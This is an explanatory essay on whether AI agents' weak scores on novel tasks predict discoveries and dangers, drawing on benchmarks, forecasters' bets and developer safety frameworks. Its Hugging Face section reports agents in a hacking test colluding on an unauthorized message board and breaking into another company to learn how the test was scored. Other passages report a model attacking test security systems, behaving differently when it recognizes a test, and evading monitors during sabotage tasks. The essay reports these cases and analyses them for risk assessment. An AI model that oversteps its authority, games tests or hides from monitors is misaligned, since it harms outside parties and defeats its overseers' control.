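TasteVal gives agents the problem and the Minecraft study gives them the goal, so neither tests whether an agent can tell which problems are worth solving. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. After experienced researchers had discussed their disagreements about the proposals, the team kept 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident. The team estimates that a human researcher would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

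With 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be from about 50% to 70%, so it may have been little better than guessing. It seems to have been worse than the researchers at predicting researchers' preferences. It is harder to say whether it was worse at picking good research, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded.

How quickly this ability improves could greatly change forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The trend also raised the chance, from 51% to 88%, that improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the one before. They call these results naive extrapolations, and they had to assume that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to design experiments.

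They also tried an economic model in which the outcome depends on how much of the work people still do. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, algorithmic progress sustains itself under most of the model's plausible assumptions. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and it doesn't sustain itself at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. If AI remains weak at choosing problems, companies would have one reason to keep paying those researchers.

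## Whether the gaps foretold what came next

Most of the gaps described so far are old enough to check against later results. The table lists one measurement from each kind of evidence, what a forecaster might reasonably have concluded from it, and what happened over roughly the next year.

| Evidence | Gap and date | What it suggested | What followed | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | Models from mid-to-late 2025 solved nine of Wiz's ten websites but searched too narrowly | Agents miss routes that nobody points out | In 2026, GPT-6 Astra broke through a simulated network with no planted way in | Unusual route |
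| Real software flaws | GPT-4.1 (2025) reproduced 9.4% of flaws with a description and 3.5% without | Discovery is much harder than reproduction | In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 271 unknown Firefox flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found | Known kind of error in a new place |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026 | Agents can't work out unknown rules | With the standard harness, the best score was 62.7% in September and 81.2% in December | Unknown rules |
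| Altered problems | In early 2025, o1-mini fell from 94.3% to 78.5% when the old method stopped working | Models apply memorized methods where they don't fit | Models won gold at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad and got perfect scores a year later | Familiar problem, different method |
| Open mathematics | In early 2025, models had proved no theorem that mathematicians cared about | Models can't produce new results | In January 2026, AI solved an open problem of Paul Erdős's with little help | New to humanity |
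| AI research | Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) was 0.057 times as efficient as experts on vaguely specified tasks | People must decide what to try | Claude Opus 5.0 (mid-2026) reached 0.54 | Choosing experiments |

Within about a year, later results showed that these low scores were not lasting limits, whatever the kind of novelty. This is partly a selection effect, because researchers publish tests that current models fail, and a score near zero has almost no room to fall. Only the games and the AI research tasks compare the same test at both dates, and Jaffe and Sherburn published both of their figures in 2026, too late for the first to inform a forecast. In the other four rows, the later result comes from a different task. The table shows that agents got better at novel tasks, but not that the gap closed, because performance on familiar tasks was rising too.

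The gaps were a better guide to the order of events. In mathematics, agents combined known methods, and nobody seems to have credited them with a new theory yet. In AI research, they combined published components without inventing new ones. But even the order can mislead, since the agents in CyberGym found unknown flaws before they could reliably reproduce known ones.

The gaps were a poor guide to when models would improve. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet's summary of the first ARC-AGI puzzles, on which models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, before o3 scored 75.7% that December. A forecaster who predicted every January from 2021 to 2024 that models would still fail the puzzles at the end of the year would have been right for the first three years and wrong by some 70 points in 2024, the one year when a warning would have been useful.

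### Is coping with novelty one ability?

A low score on unexplained games should worry or reassure someone thinking about cyberattacks only if working out hidden rules draws on the same ability as finding an unusual attack. Results from 2026 give reason to doubt it:

| Model | Score on the hidden games | What the same model did elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Helped find 22 security flaws that Mozilla fixed in one Firefox release |
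| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Finished a programming task that would take a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Proved the cycle double cover conjecture |

The programming task comes from MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR. Opus 4.7 needed 14 hours and $251 for it, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*. The cycle double cover conjecture is a decades-old claim that in any network that can't be cut in two by removing a single link, one can choose a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. OpenAI was puzzled that a model able to prove the conjecture did so badly at puzzle games.

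These pairs show that a model can score near zero on the games and still make discoveries elsewhere. There are several reasons why both could still depend on a shared ability.

One explanation is the harness, which did not keep Sol's reasoning between moves. When Sol could keep it, its score on the public games nearly tripled, to 38.3%. The two Claude models in the table played under a similar handicap. The harness can't be the full explanation, because 38.3% is still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, who could not be expected to settle a famous conjecture.

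Test scores are also hard to compare with lists of discoveries, because a score averages over every task while a list omits the failures. An agent that succeeds in one of every 200 attempts at anything new would score only 0.5% on a test. But if it were given 10,000 files that each contained an unknown flaw, it would find about 50 of the flaws, and that list would look impressive. To compare the two abilities, we would need to know how often the models failed when they searched Firefox for flaws or tried to prove conjectures, and companies rarely publish that.

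Knowledge could also make up for weak exploration. The conjecture used standard notation and had a large literature behind it, whereas the designers of the games removed as much cultural knowledge as they could. A model that explores only moderately well but knows a great deal would do well in mathematics and badly in the games, even if both required the same skill at exploring. If so, the games may be the purest measure of that skill but a poor guide to performance in most work, where models can use what they know.

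A better test would compare models from the same month to see whether those that lead in the games also lead in discovery. In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the hidden games and Sol 7.8%, yet it was Sol that found the WordPress flaws. However, the harness put Sol at a disadvantage, so this is not good evidence that the abilities are separate. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than Sol on the games, on Irregular's real-system challenges and on new browser flaws. But both models come from the same company, which could have improved one shared ability or trained several separate ones at once.

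ARC Prize made a narrower claim in the spring, when scores were still below 1%. It predicted that agents facing unfamiliar websites, dashboards and internal tools would often fail in the same ways as in the games, for example by settling on a wrong theory after an early success. This prediction concerns only the types of failure, so the failures in the games could be informative even if the percentage scores are not.

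### Where discovery sped up

If a single ability were the bottleneck, one might expect discoveries to speed up in many fields at about the same time. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for such changes in public records up to August and found very different patterns.

Reports of software flaws rose steeply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 in just over seven months of 2026. Curl had 9 in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. The 2026 count makes it less likely that Mythos Preview's single finding in curl was a sign that well-audited software was running out of flaws. The share of curl's flaws that were low-severity also fell, from 7 of 9 to 22 of 36. Known exploitation rose more slowly. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more published flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months but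 only 10% more flaws known to have been exploited, although exploitation often comes months or years later.

METR thought progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, though this was hard to measure. By August, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture from Stephen Smale's 1998 list. The largest results, including the Riemann proof, came later, so "somewhat" now understates the acceleration in mathematics.

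Surprisingly, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven records of optimization work, where people compete to make a program faster or better on a fixed measure. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change. AI made five of the contributions to a public contest to train a small language model quickly, but they account for little of the total progress.

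This fits poorly with the theory that agents do well wherever software can check the answer, because software can easily measure speed. METR offers several explanations, including heavier spending on finding flaws and laboratories keeping their own efficiency gains secret. The way results are counted may also matter. Each new flaw counts as a discovery even if it is no harder to find than the last one, but a new speed record has to beat the best earlier result. Counts of flaws would then rise faster than record times fall, even if agents were equally good at both tasks. METR also warns that agents collected and analysed the data and that some errors probably remain.

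### Messy tasks

METR had looked for something close to a familiar–novel gap in its own software tasks in March 2025. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* rated each task on sixteen features that make real work "messy". A task got a point if, for example, mistakes were irreversible, the environment changed while the agent worked, the agent had to seek out information, or the situation was novel. Messiness therefore includes novelty and exploration but is much broader.

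Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, by roughly 8% for each extra point of messiness. But when the researchers split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half, success rates rose at a similar pace in both, and the messier half showed no plateau. This is evidence that agents lag on messier tasks but keep improving at them. Its main weakness is that none of the tasks was very messy, so the pattern might not hold for messier work. The highest score was 8 out of 16, while METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

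Time horizons have since grown from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Some forecasters now treat clean and messy tasks separately. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It puts the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. The author seems to think that full automation also depends heavily on tasks that are harder to check or need more new ideas.

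Cotra's other forecasts suggest that messiness may hold agents back more than novelty does. In January 2026 she gave agents an 80% chance of being able to organize a child's birthday party by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. When she scored herself in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, and she considered the paper forecast beaten "in spirit", though they might not have been able to write up the results well. She could find no clear case of the birthday party. There is nothing novel about ordering a cake, but the guests reply late, the budget changes, and no program can check whether the party went well. (It is also possible that nobody wanted to pay for the computing.)

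### One capability score or several

Comparing many models' scores on many tests can also help show whether handling novel tasks is a separate ability. If the models that do well on one test do well on all the others, a single number for each model, which statisticians call a *factor*, will reproduce most of the results, and a separate score for novel tasks would add little. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to these correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has.

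*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten popular tests and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. Epoch uses this agreement between tests to justify its Capabilities Index, the single scale that METR relied on when it assessed Anthropic.

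These correlations leave more room for separate abilities than they seem to. A correlation of 0.68 means that two tests share about 46% of their variation in rank (0.68 squared), so more than half is specific to each test or noise. Including models released over a long period also inflates the correlations. Shoe size predicts reading ability quite well among all schoolchildren, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it predicts almost nothing among ten-year-olds. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* makes the same point about models released years apart, which differ on almost any task, and says this helps explain some high correlations on tests where current models do differ.

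Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a second factor of borderline significance. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. The title calls this "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models fit the pattern. The factor doesn't seem to measure novelty, since it would place open mathematics and unexplained visual games at one end and software work at the other, although all three can involve discovery.

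Other analyses disagree about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis that found three factors in 29 models (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning), with a statistical fit below the usual standard in social science. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, which should cover most of the relevant abilities before anyone counts factors. This is a serious problem here, because tests that include no discovery tasks can't reveal a factor for discovery. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, so the two don't fit on the same scale of difficulty. Its model uses four axes instead of one.

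The best statistical evidence for a separate ability comes from a test of creativity. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variation. After the researchers removed the variation that a measure of fluid reasoning could predict, one factor still explained 76.8% of what remained. They conclude that creativity isn't just reasoning. But the 76.8% figure doesn't show how much variation remained. If reasoning had accounted for nine tenths of the original differences between models, the remaining tenth could still show a strong common factor and have little practical importance. Creative range is also quite different from the ability to discover how to break into a network.

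These analyses weren't designed to test whether scores on novel tasks predict later discoveries among models with the same general score, which is what a forecaster would most like to know. Answering that would require models released within a few months of each other and tested with comparable harnesses, and a count of both their discoveries and their failed attempts.

### Ruthenis's bear case

Several people made forecasts in 2025 that relied on the absence of novelty in what language models do. The most detailed was Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, posted on LessWrong in March. In its strongest form, the argument is that language models solve only problems whose solutions are in their training data and problems very close to those, and that they look more general because nobody has a good grasp of what the training data contain. Real work requires an agent to stay on course as a task drifts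 further from any template it has memorized, and Ruthenis saw little improvement in this ability since GPT-3.5.

He predicted that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, would produce tools that were reliable on fixed tasks but failed outside them, and that it would not help much where answers are hard to check. He expected reports of AI innovating on its own to prove misleading or cherry-picked. In the 2030s, he predicted, language models would still be tools, and none would work as an autonomous engineer with ten times a normal engineer's output. He expected rival views to become implausible by the end of 2025. He added that if mathematics were "solved", which he doubted, the rest of his predictions might be invalid.

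The prediction about innovation held up for a while. Around the end of 2025, the makers of one AI system said it had solved Erdős problem 897 entirely on its own, but an essentially identical solution turned out to be in the literature already. A reader commenting on *AI #149* described this as another original insight that didn't survive scrutiny, then cited Terence Tao's verdict on Erdős problem 728. Tao said AI had solved that problem "more or less autonomously", and that nobody could find the result in the literature, only similar results with similar proofs. The prediction had clearly failed by December 2026, when Claude's counterexample settled the invariant subspace problem.

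The prediction about engineers isn't due yet, but so far it looks wrong. Assuming a 40-hour working week, Opus 4.7 did its MirrorCode task 6 to 49 times as fast as a person would. But this was a single task with a clear specification, and an engineer's job involves much more than that.

One of Ruthenis's supporting arguments was wrong. He reasoned that if models had any real autonomy, the crude agent software of 2023 would have revealed it, so he took the need for ever more elaborate scaffolding as evidence that they had none. But as with Sol on the ARC games, a model's poor results with a poor harness are weak evidence about what it can do with a good one.

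Ruthenis revised his position in October 2025, before most of the mathematical results. In *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, he argued that models could more or less automate formal mathematics without having new ideas. People can hold only a few concepts in mind and learn only so much in a lifetime, so they often have to invent a solution when a model could recall an obscure theorem that fits. He still saw no ability to innovate in the models, and gave an 80% probability to a group of scenarios in which language models never become generally intelligent and end up disappointing.

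This made the theory harder to refute, since success in mathematics, which could once have disproved it, was now compatible with every scenario. But the revision also made a risky prediction about how models would succeed, which has held up rather well. Most of the AI proofs whose methods have been examined combine known tools from a wide range of fields. His bleakest scenario has fared worse. In it, models can't complete any task both autonomously and reliably, yet Astra got through AISI's hardest network in every completed run. That scenario does allow for AI to speed up research greatly while people remain the limiting factor, which is close to what METR found at Anthropic.

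### Wyeth's missing discoveries

The researcher Cole Wyeth made a simpler claim in early 2025. He wrote that language models had passed many tests but "have never done anything important." They had memorized more than any human could, but had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and made no new connection in any science. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made much the same point that April. The argument is forceful because a person who knew the whole literature of medicine and chemistry would surely notice something that the specialists had missed.

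Abram Demski's *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* (2025) quotes the claim and asks readers for counterexamples. Demski offered one he had heard second-hand. A language model gave a chemist stuck on a synthesis a suggestion that worked, and the chemist couldn't find the idea anywhere online afterwards. Wyeth expected that no convincing example would turn up, but said that a proof of any open mathematical conjecture would count, provided nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose.

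The claim was roughly right about early 2025, but it quickly failed as a forecast. The result on Erdős problem 728 arguably met Wyeth's standard after 11 months, and the result on the cycle double cover conjecture met it beyond doubt within a year and a half. It can be hard to tell when such a claim has stopped being true. In September 2025, before either result, Aaronson credited GPT-5 with a key step in a proof, and Wyeth wondered whether this was the last time he could defend his position. Wyeth was less impressed when Aaronson added that the step should have been obvious and that a person had since found a better one.

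Wyeth suspected that much of the apparent progress came from overfitting to benchmarks. He also bet the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that METR's time horizons would level off before reaching 8 hours. Early in 2026, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Wyeth conceded. He wrote that he had underestimated how far models that reason in words could scale, and said he now thought very short timelines were more likely than not. He maintained that some of his more specific expectations had held up, such as the difficulty of getting models to reason usefully without words.

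The bet shows where the inference went wrong. A lack of discoveries was good evidence that models were missing something in early 2025, but much weaker evidence about the length of software tasks they would complete a year later, because long tasks can consist mostly of familiar steps.

### Misses by people who weren't sceptics

Ruthenis and Wyeth underestimated progress, but so did people whose forecasts didn't depend on novelty. Cotra estimates that milestones in 2026 arrived 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, and several people she respects had told her at the time that her predictions were too bullish. Nearly everyone underestimated progress that year, so it would be unfair to blame all of the sceptics' error on their reasoning about novelty.

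Experts on novel tasks were no better at forecasting. ARC Prize's expectation that AI would need more actions than people lasted about six months, and Tao's view that the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI lasted five weeks.

One forecast has proved more accurate, perhaps because it predicted a dispute rather than a limit on what models could do. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted a long argument over whether language models can make new scientific discoveries. That argument has continued, though few mathematicians now doubt that the results are new. They disagree about how original the methods are and how much credit belongs to the people who chose the problems.

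## Which dangers require novelty

Whether AI can make discoveries matters more for some dangers than for others, because much harm needs no discovery. AI can give more people access to a known method, for example by letting a novice carry out an attack that used to take years of training. It can apply a known method at greater scale or speed, so that a gang that used to research and phone ten victims a day could reach a million. It can also supply a method that nobody has used before.

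Speed alone can create a danger. Suppose the owner of a website takes ten days to install a published security fix, and attackers take two weeks to work out an attack from it. The owner is safe. If agents cut the attackers' work to one day, the owner is exposed for nine days, although the method of attack hasn't changed.

A low score on novel tasks is reassuring only about the risk that agents will invent new methods. Wider access depends on how reliably an agent completes familiar tasks and how much skill its user still needs. RAND's retest, in which agents solved every challenge with very little work from their operators, is better evidence on both than performance on any unexplained game. For scale and speed, the important figures are the success rate on familiar tasks and the cost of each attempt. An agent that completed 95% of familiar tasks for a few dollars each would be very useful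 to a criminal, even if it failed every novel one.

Agents' weakness on novel tasks is only partly reassuring even for dangers that require new methods, because an expert with a new plan may need an agent only to carry out standard steps. New methods also become familiar over time. Macaulay and colleagues found that agents began solving hacking challenges once someone had published a solution, and the same could happen with a real attack.

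### Known and novel threats in the developers' frameworks

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how capable a model must be before the company strengthens its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new route "with no ready precedent". OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons.

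| Framework | Known threats | Novel threats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 15, 2025) | High: helps novices "create known biological or chemical threats" | Critical: enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 8, 2026) | Significantly helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use potentially catastrophic weapons | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new ones |

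*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. The company still applied the existing thresholds to GPT-6 Astra in September.

Both frameworks assume different users for known and novel threats. The thresholds for known threats concern novices. Anthropic's threshold for novel threats concerns a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhDs, but would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model would meet this threshold if it could replace such a specialist, which it might do partly by knowing what they know, without inventing much itself.

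OpenAI's Critical level doesn't always require novelty either. A model also reaches it if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the whole process of making "a regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention. A regulated threat is already known, so in that case what's new is the automation. Both companies also have thresholds for AI research that depend largely on how much the research speeds up.

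OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", but an old kind of harm qualifies if it was previously impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* bases its weapons threshold on whether a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale. It does not separate known weapons from novel ones, which avoids arguments about what counts as novel but gives testers less guidance on whether to look for practical help or for invention.

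### Tests of practical skill and of design

OpenAI's biological tests for its High level measure how well a model troubleshoots laboratory work, because OpenAI believes that a lack of practical skill is one of the main obstacles for novices. Its tests for the Critical level measure how well the model predicts the results of experiments, as a rough substitute for designing something new. This table gives the results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The High scores count refusals as successes, so they are an upper estimate of what the model can do.

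| Test | Level | Threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | High | 54% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | High | 80% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | High | 36.4% | 63.5% |
| Variants of a virus shell | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Changes to a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entry of bat viruses into cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
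| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | Critical | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

Astra passed three of the four High thresholds and none of the Critical ones, so OpenAI treats it as High in biology. If refusals counted as failures, it would have passed only two of the High thresholds. OpenAI based the Critical thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls its approach to them preliminary.

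A known threat can still be an unfamiliar task for the model. The questions about unwritten knowledge are meant to be obscure to anyone who hasn't worked in the field or tried the procedure, and OpenAI has never published them. A model may have been trained on many descriptions of a method without learning why it fails in practice. So where a method depends on knowledge that nobody wrote down, a low score on tasks outside the training data could be somewhat reassuring about wider access too, though Astra's results offer little of that reassurance.

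OpenAI has retired its hacking tests for the High level, including a set of capture-the-flag challenges, because models now solve nearly every task in them. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or if it can carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish when given only a general goal.

To test for this, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra took 12 hours to build a working attack on the operating system. The browser attack took 29 hours, plus another 12 after the experts noticed that their copy lacked some of the official release's protections. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold, although Irregular, which tested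 the model separately, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Critical hacking ability doesn't require a new kind of attack. The flaws in Firefox and WordPress were known kinds of error that nobody had noticed there. A model that found enough flaws like these in well-protected systems could meet the first of OpenAI's two conditions.

Anthropic names no fixed tests for its thresholds because, it says, AI is developing too quickly to specify them in detail in advance. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the danger is low. This is sensible when tests go out of date within months, but outsiders can't tell beforehand which result would change the company's mind.

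### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's report on Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

The AI tool belonged to the victim, Binance, not to the attacker. In The Jerusalem Post that November, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element in the theft and that none of the other steps needed AI.

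If Segal is right, the attackers could have managed most of the theft without AI, so it is poor evidence of how much AI helps attackers. It does show how much harm patient people can do with familiar methods. Months of preparation limit how many companies a group can target at once. Agents that took over much of that work could allow more thefts of the same kind, even if they got no better at inventing anything.

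The $6.3 billion is about 3% of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. One such theft falls well short of the definition, but a method that attackers could repeat cheaply might meet it, since about 32 thefts of that size would total $200 billion.

A score on novel tasks would also have been a poor guide to the risk from Binance's own tool. That risk depends more on how easily an outsider can mislead a tool that has access to something valuable. OpenAI tests one form of this weakness by hiding malicious instructions in material that a model reads. The share of these attacks that its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so failures fell from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 476. An attacker who can try thousands of times may still get through.

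### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the hacking test ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had been told to solve the test, and nobody had authorized them to attack another company. In August, after a brief independent investigation, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

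Unusual routes probably matter more when an agent pursues a goal its operators didn't intend. A criminal can choose among thousands of targets and attack the ones with ordinary weaknesses, but an agent in a test has to start from one environment, where its operators have tried to close every route they could think of. Any route still open is more likely to be one they didn't expect.

But this argument assumes that the operators took the obvious precautions. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says later tests indicate that the safeguards on its public products at the time would probably have prevented the incident. If so, the agents succeeded partly because ordinary protections were missing. Finding a way out was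 less surprising than leaving their task and working together.

Large numbers of agents also make rare discoveries more likely. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.5% chance of finding an unusual route, at least one would almost certainly find it. Copies of the same model tend to overlook the same things, so the true chance that any of them finds it would be lower. But once one agent posts the route on a shared message board, it becomes a known method for all the others. Even a very low average score on novel tasks may therefore offer little reassurance about a group of a thousand agents.

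An agent that can find an unusual route won't necessarily look for one. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. With its normal safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests. Astra never did, even though it is much better at novel tasks. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, and that the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

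The advantage of an unusual route also depends on what the operators watch for. A monitor that recognizes common attacks will probably miss an uncommon one. OpenAI's new system checks a model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its authority, whatever the method. According to Constantin, the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required and is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Such monitoring is weaker if a model can hide its reasoning, and Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

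Some misaligned agents wouldn't need an unusual route because they would already have access. Anthropic's threshold for this danger covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, but only a "moderate capacity" for acting on their own and hiding it. An agent that helps to train and test its successor could meet this description even if it couldn't solve unfamiliar puzzles.

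OpenAI's framework puts more weight on hacking ability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This trigger would have covered the agents at Hugging Face, but it is less suited to an agent that misuses access its operators gave it.

### Whether the worst outcomes depend on discovery

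One could still argue that novel-task scores deserve the most weight because the worst outcomes depend on discovery. Societies prepare for known threats with vaccines, security fixes and trained staff, but a new threat could get past all of them. OpenAI's framework describes novel operations as generally the most serious hacking threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". It also warns that millions of people could die if the ability to create a new biological threat spread. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons likewise concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19.

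General tests of novelty might also give warnings that tests for particular threats miss, because a method that nobody has thought of is hard to name in advance. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific dangers that someone has named and can measure.

How much weight a danger should get depends on its likelihood as well as its severity. Suppose an attack with a known method has a 5% chance per year and would kill 1,000 people, an average of 50 deaths a year, while an attack with a new method would kill a million. If the new attack has a 0.01% chance per year, it averages 100 deaths a year and is the greater danger, but at 0.001% it averages 10 and is the lesser one. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities to within a factor of ten, so a forecaster can't ignore either danger.

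Catastrophe does not require discovery, either. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons also concerns catastrophic damage, and the danger there is that more people could cause it.

The view also depends on novel-task scores tracking the relevant kind of discovery, and scores on general tests may not. From Sol to Astra, the score on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games rose about eightfold with the standard harness. On OpenAI's biological design tests, scores went from 0.529 to 0.528 for the virus shell, from 0.43 to 0.45 for cell entry, and from 0.30 to 0.40 for the human protein. Someone who used the games to forecast dangerous biological design would have expected a much larger jump. The comparison is rough because the harness held Sol back in the games and the biological tests may depend more on specialist data than on discovery. Hacking ability did rise sharply along with the game scores, but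 OpenAI could see that directly in its hacking tests.

Invention is also only part of what a new weapon would require. OpenAI worked with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to identify five bottlenecks: creative ideas, novel design, help with laboratory work, help with operations, and laboratory automation. Its four Critical tests all concern design, and none measures whether a model produces dangerous ideas of its own. Even if a model did well at both ideas and design, its user might still fail at the laboratory work. An expert who had already worked out what to make could also get help from a model that did badly at both.

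## What a growing gap would mean

In a simple model, the gap between agents' performance on familiar and novel tasks can grow for more than a year and then disappear without any change in the underlying trend. A growing gap therefore does not necessarily mean that agents are getting better at known patterns and little else.

### The same curve, a year apart

Scores on a fixed test often follow an S-shaped curve, because they start near zero, rise quickly in the middle and can't go above 100%. The standard formula for such a curve is the logistic:

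score = 1 / (1 + e^(−4t))

Here *t* is the number of years since the score reached 50%, and the 4 sets the steepness. The odds of success grow about 55-fold (e⁴) every year, and a score takes one year to rise from 12% to 88%. This is fast but plausible, since the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard harness rose about three times as steeply between March and September 2026, from 0.5% to 62.7%, although that score measures efficiency as well as success.

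Now suppose that novel tasks follow exactly the same curve one year later.

| Date, relative to familiar tasks reaching 50% | Familiar | Novel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year before | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8 points |
| The same day | 50.0% | 1.8% | 48 points |
| Half a year after | 88.1% | 11.9% | 76 points |
| One year after | 98.2% | 50.0% | 48 points |
| Two years after | 99.97% | 98.2% | 1.8 points |

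The gap grows while familiar scores are on the steep part of their curve, and shrinks once they have little room left to rise and novel scores start to climb. A forecaster who measured the gap on only the first three dates would see it grow from 2 points to 76, and might well conclude that agents were stuck on familiar patterns. Six months later, the gap would have shrunk by 28 points. The lag is one year throughout, and the odds ratio stays at about 55.

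### A delay or a ceiling

This model assumes that novel scores eventually catch up. Suppose instead that they start with the same early growth but level off at 30%.

| Date, relative to familiar tasks reaching 50% | Novel, one year behind | Novel, ceiling of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| About three months after | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Half a year after | 11.9% | 9.3% |
| One year after | 50.0% | 23.1% |
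| Two years after | 98.2% | 29.8% |

A tester would need about 7,000 tasks to tell 5.0% from 4.5% with reasonable confidence, even if they knew the growth rate and timing exactly. Nine months later, 20 tasks would be enough.

The early scores are so similar because a ceiling has little effect until a score gets near it. On a logistic curve, growth is proportional to the current score and to the share of room left below the ceiling. At a score of 1%, a curve with a ceiling of 100% has 99% of its room left and a curve with a ceiling of 30% has about 97%, so they grow at almost the same speed.

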